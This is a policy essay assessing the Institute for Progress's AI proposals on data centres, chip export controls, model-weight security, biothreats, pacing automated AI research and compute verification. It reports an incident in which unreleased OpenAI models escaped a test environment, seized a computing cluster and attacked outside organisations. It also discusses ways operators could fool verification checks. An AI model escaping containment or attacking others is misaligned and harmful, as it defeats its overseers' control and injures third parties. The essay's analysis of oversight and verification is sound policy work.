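By 2026, local opposition had become a bigger obstacle to building data centres than IFP's first plan allowed for. In June, Monterey Park in California became the first American city to ban data centres by public vote, according to GovTech's *These SoCal Residents Are Nation’s First to Ban Data Centers* (2026). Maine's governor vetoed what would have been the first statewide ban, and Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill to freeze construction nationwide, according to the Washington Examiner's *Data center bans don’t protect communities. They paralyze them* (2026). In its August report on automated AI R&D, IFP counted fourteen states considering a moratorium and noted that New York had paused permits for the largest data centres. It also cited a Gallup poll in which a large majority of Americans opposed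 an AI data centre in their area.

Candidates in both parties distanced themselves from data centres before the midterm elections. Drapeau (2026) argues that the industry is offering a bad bargain as well as getting bad publicity. The Daily Caller News Foundation reported that the House Judiciary Committee pulled a bill to limit lawsuits over data centres' environmental reviews after the Republican Thomas Massie objected that "no industry deserves special treatment under the law".

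Under IFP's revised plan, in the August report, a community would first volunteer to host a zone, and its state and local governments would have to approve. Federal agencies would then check the site's power supply, security and environmental suitability, and a statute would give the chosen zones faster permits. Before benefiting, a developer would have to sign an enforceable agreement with the community. The agreement could include direct payments, guaranteed property tax, school funding, apprenticeships or compute for local universities. Congress would pay for independent advisers so that small towns could negotiate with large companies.

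This is a real change from 2025, when IFP was considering how Washington might override local zoning. Brookings' *Why community benefit agreements are necessary for data centers* (2026) had already recommended such agreements in January. The drawback is that developers now get fast permits mainly in return for benefits to residents, and the old demand for strict security has moved to separate proposals.

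Some critics doubt the benefits will arrive. AI Now Institute's *Oppose State “Special Economic Zones”* objects that earlier zones rarely helped residents and lacked accountability, and LeRoy (2026) is also sceptical in *‘Community Benefits’ from a Hyperscale Data Center are a Mighty Tall Order*. Jobs are a poor argument for data centres. A completed data centre employs an average of 157 permanent workers, and public subsidies come to $1.4–2.1 million per permanent job, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Empowering Communities through Community Benefit Agreements in AI-Fueled Data Center Development*.

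Cash is more promising. ChinaTalk's *Blaming China for Datacenter NIMBYism Is Cope* uses the example of a 1.6 GW project planned for DeForest, a village of about 11,500 people. Paying every resident $10,000 a year would cost $115 million, or 3.8% of the data centre's expected revenue of $3 billion. That would be a larger share of profit, and the same sum would win much less goodwill in a city of a million. IFP's guaranteed payments could work well in places like DeForest if the agreements are as enforceable as IFP wants.

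To keep data centres from raising other customers' electricity bills, IFP would require developers to build, bring or buy enough new power generation, pay for grid upgrades, and make long-term commitments so that others don't pay for abandoned projects. It also proposes a Grid Infrastructure Fund, through which data centre companies would insure households against that risk. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to President Trump, finds no evidence that data centres are yet a major cause of higher household rates, but wants similar protections before demand grows.

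IFP replies to environmental concerns that NEPA only prescribes a procedure, and that laws with actual limits, such as the Clean Water Act, would still apply. This is fair for categorical exclusions, but it doesn't cover everything in the 2025 plan, which also proposed an exemption from the Endangered Species Act and suggested classifying some reviews, partly to make it harder for opponents to sue.

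IFP's proposals also leave local consent incomplete. AI Now Institute's *Establish Federal Deference to State and Local Power* calls for states and towns to keep control over energy infrastructure as well as data centres. IFP would let FERC approve a transmission line if a state hasn't done so within a year. A town could therefore refuse a data centre but still have a power line built nearby to serve one elsewhere. IFP reasonably argues that one state shouldn't block a line that benefits a whole region, but the people along the route still wouldn't have opted in.

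### How China gets compute without approved sales

New data centres at home would add less to America's advantage if Chinese companies could use American chips elsewhere. IFP's August report names three routes to these chips besides approved sales, but it doesn't estimate how much compute each supplies, so it is hard to know which to close first.

One is smuggling, in which a buyer in a third country orders restricted chips and ships them on to China. IFP wants American chipmakers to keep track of their customers and BIS to build a registry of chips from the chipmakers' records. It also wants technical checks on where chips are and more money for BIS investigations.

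Chinese designers can also use cut-out companies. A firm in a third country orders chips from a foreign manufacturer such as TSMC or Samsung and hides that it is buying for a Chinese company. US rules already restrict such orders, but IFP says the government is choosing not to enforce them. IFP wants the rules enforced, which needs no new law, though officials would still have to find out who is behind each order.

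Chinese companies can legally rent American chips through cloud services, and a ban on sales is much less useful if they continue to do so. The White House says Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, trained Kimi K3 on Nvidia GB300s in Thailand. IFP called K3 the best Chinese model at the time. The GB300 belongs to the Blackwell generation, so Moonshot could rent better chips than the H200s whose sale Washington had debated for months.

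IFP wants BIS and Congress to close the gap. In its work on exports, it suggests that cloud companies could help by checking who their customers are, recording basic patterns of use and cutting off access if necessary. These measures would have to apply to foreign cloud companies as well as American ones, or Chinese developers could switch providers.

### Checking where a chip is

Location verification would help against smuggling but not against rental, since the chips in Thailand were where their owner said they were. In the simplest version, each chip holds a secret digital key. A server at a known place sends the chip a random message, the chip signs it with the key, and the server measures how long the answer takes. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the answer arrives within 10 milliseconds, the signal has covered at most 2,000 kilometres there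 and back, so the chip is within 1,000 kilometres. A server in Kuala Lumpur could use this to rule out mainland China. Without the key, a smuggler can't make a chip look nearer than it is, only farther away by delaying the answer.

The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would give the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on advanced chips before export. Exporters would have to report chips that had been diverted or tampered with. In August 2026, IFP was still asking Congress to pass the bill. IFP would also loosen export limits for chips with features such as location verification. IFP fellow Tao Burga wrote a chapter on conditional export controls for *The Techno-Industrial Policy Playbook* (2025), a joint publication with three other organisations.

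Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, argued in August 2025 that backdoors and remote "kill switches" in chips would give hackers a way in and destroy trust in American technology. This is a strong objection to a switch that turns chips off, but a much weaker one to a check that only requires a chip to sign a message, and IFP specifies that verification should preserve privacy. IFP also points out that Nvidia has already built location verification for its Blackwell chips. That feature is voluntary, so it won't catch smugglers, who can leave it off.

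The concern about trust is harder to answer. In July 2025, Chinese regulators questioned Nvidia about supposed backdoors in its H20 chip, and buyers elsewhere may not care much about the difference between a location check and a kill switch.

Location verification also has technical limits. In its March 2025 submission, IFP described leading chips as very vulnerable to physical attack, so a skilled smuggler might extract the key. A chip that doesn't respond may be in China or just offline. Location verification still seems worth having, even if some smugglers beat it, because it would make smuggling slower and more expensive and give BIS's few inspectors a list of chips to look for.

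### The Gulf deals and the exports programme

IFP doesn't oppose chip exports in general. In early 2025 it worried that Gulf states would use cheap energy and government money to attract data centres that could otherwise be built in the US. In May, President Trump announced AI deals with the Gulf, including a planned 5 GW campus in Abu Dhabi, as large as one of IFP's proposed zones.

By March 2026 IFP had accepted the deals. In *America's AI Exports Program*, it treats them as proof that Washington can reach ambitious agreements, but considers them hard to repeat because the agreement with the United Arab Emirates took a year of high-level work. It opposes further subsidies for the region because American companies are already investing heavily there.

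The report covers a programme Trump created in July 2025 to promote packages of American chips, models and applications abroad. IFP would rather have American companies run cloud services for foreign customers than sell them the chips, especially outside close allies, because customers get access sooner and the provider can cut them off. Governments that worry about foreign control could have data centres on their own territory with confidential computing, which protects data even while a chip is processing it. IFP also recommends small packages for countries with little demand. As a warning, it cites a 1 GW data centre planned for Kenya by Microsoft and the Emirati company G42, on which construction had reportedly not begun more than a year after the announcement.

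IFP wants companies to verify users, document use and report on compliance when foreign customers get direct access to a lot of advanced compute. It would add location verification and stronger cybersecurity for risky destinations. Small exports would remain nearly free of restrictions, which would help American companies enter new markets but might also help smugglers accumulate chips through repeated small shipments.

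IFP would concentrate public money on large countries where Chinese firms are competing, such as Brazil, Egypt and Indonesia. This is awkward in Indonesia, which IFP lists as both a priority market and a known transshipment point for chips, so it would get both American financing and extra American checks. IFP admits the risk but thinks leaving such countries to China would be worse. It also warns that many governments fear dependence on the US, and location checks are unlikely to reassure them.

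IFP first sent these recommendations to the Commerce Department in December 2025. In *Department of Commerce Announces New American AI Exports Program Phase* (2026), the department invited proposals on 16 March, two weeks after IFP published its report. According to Mondaq, a legal news service, officials would consider export controls, end use and cybersecurity when choosing packages, and give the chosen ones priority in licence reviews. IFP had asked for something similar, though security criteria are an obvious thing to include. It had also asked the department to let American companies apply without forming a consortium, but the department still addressed its invitation to consortia.

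## How would it prepare for more capable and more dangerous AI?

IFP has views on what people should build with AI, and in what order. Its *The Launch Sequence* proposes specific AI projects. The collection opened in August 2025 with fifteen essays and now has seventeen, ten on science and seven on security.

*Preparing for Launch*, a foreword from the Institute for Progress (IFP), argues that markets will produce some useful applications of AI too late or not at all. Nobody makes much money from checking whether published studies replicate, or from testing a drug that no one can patent. Companies also underinvest in preventing harm that would mostly fall on other people. The order of inventions matters because AI that finds software flaws can help attackers or defenders, depending on who uses it first. IFP therefore wants governments and philanthropists to pay for protective uses of AI early.

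This is standard economics, but companies have done more than the argument implies. Anthropic and OpenAI have each started programmes that use AI to find and fix software flaws. In 2026, IFP described its own proposal, Operation Patchlight, as a more ambitious version of those programmes.

A typical essay identifies a problem, explains why companies won't solve it, and says which agencies should act. In January 2026 IFP asked the public for more ideas. Applicants send a pitch of 200–400 words, and IFP helps the winners write a full plan, meet funders and find someone to lead the project. Applicants whose plans are published get $10,000.

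### Rewriting insecure code

Much of the world's essential software is written in C and C++, older languages that let a program read or write parts of memory it shouldn't touch. These memory errors account for about 70% of security flaws in C and C++ programs, and attackers use them to crash systems or run their own code. A newer language, Rust, prevents most of them by rejecting unsafe code before it can run. The Institute for Progress paper *The Great Refactor* (2025) proposes using AI to translate 100 million lines of open-source code into Rust before 2030, for about $100 million. A temporary non-profit would pick widely used components with few maintainers, translate them, test that the old and new versions behave the same, and persuade people to switch.

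IFP expects this to save about $2 billion. It assumes that a flaw costs $3,000 to fix and that attackers exploit 0.5% of flaws, at an average cost of $4.8 million each. The average flaw therefore costs $27,000, including $24,000 from attacks. Saving $2 billion would mean removing about 74,000 memory flaws, or one in every 1,350 lines. That rate is believable for neglected C code, but the savings also depend on users installing the new versions, and IFP lists slow adoption among the project's risks.

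The budget of $1 a line looks very low next to the older industry estimate cited by Wallach (2026), which was $1 trillion to rewrite a billion lines, or $1,000 a line. AI has probably closed most of that gap for translating the code, and IFP already thought in 2025 that human review was the main bottleneck.

The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, was already funding research on translating code before IFP published its proposal. University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Translating Legacy Code for a Safer Future* (2025) describes one such project, which combines AI with mathematical methods for checking the result. IFP's proposal mainly adds work to get people to use the translated code. Shared components are a sensible target, because the Australian Signals Directorate, Australia's cybersecurity agency, examined three projects written in memory-safe languages and found that all three relied on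 components written in unsafe ones. IFP seems not to have found a funder, since in August 2026 it still described the Great Refactor as something that "could be set up".

### Protecting models from theft

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model, and anyone who copies them has the model. RAND, a research organisation, has defined a scale for protecting them. Security Level 2 should stop opportunistic professional hackers, and Security Level 5 should stop the most capable states. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, the Institute for Progress points out that Google DeepMind planned only Level 2 protection even for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties. The Institute blames competition between companies for this, as it did in its plan for special compute zones.

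The essay proposes that the government develop the tools for Level 5 over two to three years. Companies wouldn't have to reach Level 5 immediately, but they or government agencies could adopt the tools quickly if necessary. The work would involve more secure software and chips, staff screening, and regular test attacks by American intelligence agencies. The government would also build a small secure data centre to run finished models but not train them. RAND estimates that a first version would cost $37–50 million and a larger one $277–345 million. Preparing for Level 5 would cost far less than reaching it, because full-scale facilities would cost tens of billions.

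Few people dispute the problem. The America First Policy Institute's *America Needs a Comprehensive National Security Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* also finds that no major AI company can stop a sophisticated state from stealing its best models. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes a group of more than 50 participants, including decision-makers at AI companies, who are developing a technical roadmap for solving it. But in August 2026 IFP reported that no commercial AI data centre was close to Level 5.

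### X-Labs

X-Labs is the Launch Sequence proposal that has come closest to adoption. The standard American grant for biomedical research gives one lead researcher about $600,000 a year for three to five years for a specified project. The Institute for Progress's *How X-Labs Can Unleash AI-Driven Scientific Breakthroughs* argues that this can't pay for the computing, data and engineers that AI-driven science needs. It proposes funding 25 independent labs at $10–50 million a year each for seven years, or $1.75–8.75 billion in total. Some labs would do open-ended basic science, some would fix a specific bottleneck such as a missing dataset, and others would make small grants to early ideas. At most 70% of the labs could renew their funding.

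In May 2026 the National Science Foundation (NSF) announced $1.5 billion over ten years for a programme also called X-Labs. It uses the same flexible contracts that IFP recommended. The NSF credited think tanks, among others, with informing the design but didn't name any. However, Erwin Gianchandani, who leads the part of NSF that runs X-Labs, had endorsed the Launch Sequence in a statement on IFP's website. This is much better evidence of influence than the overlap between IFP's requests and the AI Action Plan. The idea also has earlier origins. Ruiz (2026) interviewed Gianchandani and Adam Russell, who runs the programme, for IFP's Statecraft in *A New Model for Science Funding*. Russell connected X-Labs to earlier discussions of focused research organisations, which are temporary non-profits like the one IFP wants for the Great Refactor.

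NSF changed IFP's proposal a good deal. NSF chooses the topics, starting with scientific instruments and quantum systems and adding AI for physical systems in September. Teams get $1.5 million for nine months, and those that advance get $10–50 million a year for two to three years, according to Physics World's *National Science Foundation’s X-Labs initiative draws fire as ‘terrible idea’*. IFP had wanted seven years of stable funding so that teams could change direction as they learned. NSF's staged competition is closer to another Launch Sequence essay. Reinhardt's *Teaching AI How Science Actually Works* proposes 20 pilot organisations, five of which would go on to larger grants.

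Neal Lane, a former NSF director, called X-Labs a "terrible idea" because he thinks the administration is moving money out of basic research to pay for an experiment. Physics World reports that other NSF programmes could lose up to 30% of their budgets. Spending on X-Labs averages $150 million a year, under 2% of NSF's roughly $9 billion budget, which is too little to explain cuts that large. But Lane's worry is reasonable, and IFP intended X-Labs to add to ordinary grants, not replace them.

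### Biological threats

IFP is more pessimistic about biology than about software. Defenders can use AI to find and patch a software flaw quickly, but protecting people from a new virus takes factories, supplies and equipment in buildings. IFP thinks attackers are limited more by knowledge, including practical laboratory know-how, which AI can increasingly supply. AI would then speed up attacks more than defences.

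The evidence is mixed. IFP notes that AI models outperform human virologists on questions about troubleshooting laboratory procedures and can design working viral genomes. But it concedes that, as of mid-2025, AI gave novices no statistically significant help in creating biological weapons. If novices still fail because they lack hands-on skill, attackers face physical limits too, and IFP's contrast is weaker than it looks. But models have improved a lot since mid-2025, and a non-significant result doesn't rule out a small effect, which could matter a great deal when the possible harm is a pandemic. The methods for measuring such effects are also unsettled. NIST, the government standards institute that houses CAISI, is taking comments until February 2027 on draft practices for evaluating how much AI helps people do harm.

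IFP's first remedy is to require companies that make custom DNA to screen their customers and check orders for dangerous sequences. It also wants the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention to spend $80 million a year on an early-warning system. The system would sequence all the genetic material in samples from travellers, wastewater and hospitals, so it could detect a pathogen that nobody was looking for. Congress would fund stockpiles of respirators and keep factories ready to make vaccines and drugs. The government would also run large trials of ways to clean indoor air, such as far-UVC, a type of ultraviolet light that inactivates germs.

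Most of these measures would also help against natural pandemics, so they are probably worthwhile even if AI never helps a terrorist. The case for DNA screening depends more on the threat of deliberate misuse.

### The case for preparing to slow down

In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support international work on tools to "pace" automated AI R&D, the use of AI to do the research that produces better AI. IFP assessed the letter's three claims in its report of 6 August.

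The letter's first claim is that companies are close to fully automating AI research. IFP considers this uncertain but supported by evidence. METR, which evaluates AI models, had found that the length of software tasks AI can complete was doubling about every seven months, and in November it put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. Anthropic's models improved performance on an open problem in AI safety by 97%, compared with 23% for two human researchers. The evidence was less clear on whether automation was speeding up AI progress overall. Anthropic's tests showed a faster trend, while tests by the research group Epoch AI showed no speed-up as of August.

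IFP finds the second claim, that automation would be dangerous, plausible but hard to measure. AI could gain new abilities before defences against them are ready, humans could lose track of what models are doing, and a company could gain great power by keeping its best models to itself. The evidence is strongest for loss of control. In July, several copies of unreleased OpenAI models escaped an isolated test environment, took over an OpenAI computing cluster and attacked outside organisations, including the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI could still shut them down because they were running on its servers.

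The third claim is that the option to pace is a good response. IFP thinks whether it is depends on its design, and proposes an "if-then" version. Experts would decide in advance which kinds of automated research are too risky. If a company crossed a threshold, it would get incentives to move staff and compute to safety research, to defences for society, or to putting existing AI to wider use. AI could still improve much faster than it does today.

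Until then, IFP recommends 23 preparatory measures that it considers "low-regret". Its criteria are that a measure should

- target only serious and irreversible harms;
- slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible;
- cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if the risks never materialise;
- not put cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage;
- not create a regulator that someone is likely to misuse.

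### Who would set the thresholds?

IFP would have CAISI draft the thresholds with advice from AI companies, chipmakers and independent evaluators. It wants CAISI to have 184 staff, at least $84 million a year and direct access to a senior official. The America First Policy Institute suggested a similar budget of $50–100 million. CAISI would place staff inside AI companies and could pay the companies to do safety work. It already had some access by June 2026, when CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reported testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. (The body has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.)

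The budget is tiny compared with the hundreds of billions that technology companies are spending on compute, and the government clearly needs more expertise. CAISI's independence is a harder problem, because the center would rely on companies for access and might pay them, while also deciding when their research had become too dangerous.

The thresholds are still vague. IFP's examples include an AI-designed biological weapon that someone could make below a certain cost, and a series of incidents that cause a certain amount of harm. It gives no numbers, so it's unclear whether July's attacks would have crossed one. Crossing a threshold would also only "trigger consideration" of moving resources, and IFP leaves open whether the government should influence where they go, so a company in a close race could carry on as before.

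IFP wants binding rules on disclosure. It supports bills that would make companies report serious incidents involving models they use internally, and it notes that neither California's nor New York's AI safety law would have required OpenAI to disclose July's attacks. The administration has preferred voluntary measures. *Trump Order Renames AI To Super Intelligence* (Leong, 2026) reports that company heads signed a voluntary framework for self-regulation in September.

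Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further than IFP in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). He wants mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and government power to block risky training. He also wants companies to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. A fixed wait is easier to enforce than IFP's thresholds, but it would delay harmless as well as dangerous research.

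Critics object to Amodei's plan for different reasons. Axios reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called it "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect the companies they are supposed to restrain. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that Anthropic's decision to delay training its next model by six weeks would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two to three days. Sacks' objection applies less to IFP's plan because it gives the government no power to block training, but the worry that pacing would achieve very little applies more.

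### Checking what others do with their compute

If American companies alone slowed down, Chinese ones could catch up. IFP therefore wants better AI verification, which would let companies or countries check how others use compute without seeing their secrets. By some optimistic counts, barely 50 people in the world work on it. IFP proposes a consortium of government, industry and philanthropy, led partly by CAISI, to test four main methods.

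| Method | How it works | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Power metering | Meters record a data centre's electricity use, which is typically higher and peaks more sharply during training than during inference | Operators might disguise one as the other |
| Chip mechanisms | Secure parts of a chip report what it is running | Today's versions are limited |
| Re-running samples | A system repeats a small part of the work and compares the results | Operators might leave work out of their records |
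| AI inspectors | A trusted AI looks at secret data, reports only whether someone broke the agreement, and has its memory wiped | Operators might trick the AI |

If 1% of a data centre's jobs break an agreement, re-running a random sample of 300 gives inspectors about a 95% chance of finding at least one. But this only works for jobs that inspectors know about, so IFP would also have American intelligence agencies look for undeclared data centres.

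The consortium would lend researchers expensive hardware and offer prizes. In the most ambitious contest, teams would run real AI workloads under mock agreements and win money for cheating undetected or for catching other teams doing so. This is a good way to find weaknesses, though IFP admits that real spies would be much better at cheating.

Even good verification might not support the kind of pacing IFP wants. AI systems that do research run largely on inference, so a data centre full of them could look much like one serving customers. IFP also says it may be impossible to verify that a company is training a model only to make it safer. But its version of pacing depends on moving resources from risky research to safety research, which requires telling the two apart. Verification seems more likely to support blunter limits, such as a cap on total training. Verification also conflicts somewhat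 with Security Level 5, because monitoring equipment can give hackers another way in.

### Would a longer lead help?

IFP wants a longer American lead over China partly so that American companies have time to be careful. This makes sense for the country as a whole, but much less for any one company. OpenAI's closest competitors are American, and IFP, in its essay on Security Level 5, blames competition among American companies for their weak security. A longer national lead would lead to more caution only if the companies agreed to use the extra time that way or the government made them.

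If China is behind in AI, it may welcome an agreement that limits the leader, but it may also refuse one that keeps it in second place. IFP wants American spies to target Chinese AI companies while diplomats work with China on joint safety guidelines. It points out that the US and the Soviet Union cooperated on nuclear non-proliferation while competing in other areas. The US and China agreed to an AI dialogue in September 2026 despite chip controls, but binding limits would be much harder to negotiate.

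The lead would also be temporary. IFP notes that the compute needed to train a model of a given ability may be falling at least tenfold a year, and that theft could end the lead at any time. Security and defences are therefore more urgent than the lead.

Many of IFP's measures are as cheap as it claims, including CAISI's budget, the early-warning system and verification research. The label "low-regret" fits its controls on chipmaking equipment less well, because they cost American and allied companies sales and may help Chinese toolmakers grow. The controls could still be worth it, but mainly if powerful AI arrives soon, and a low-regret policy shouldn't depend on that sort of prediction.
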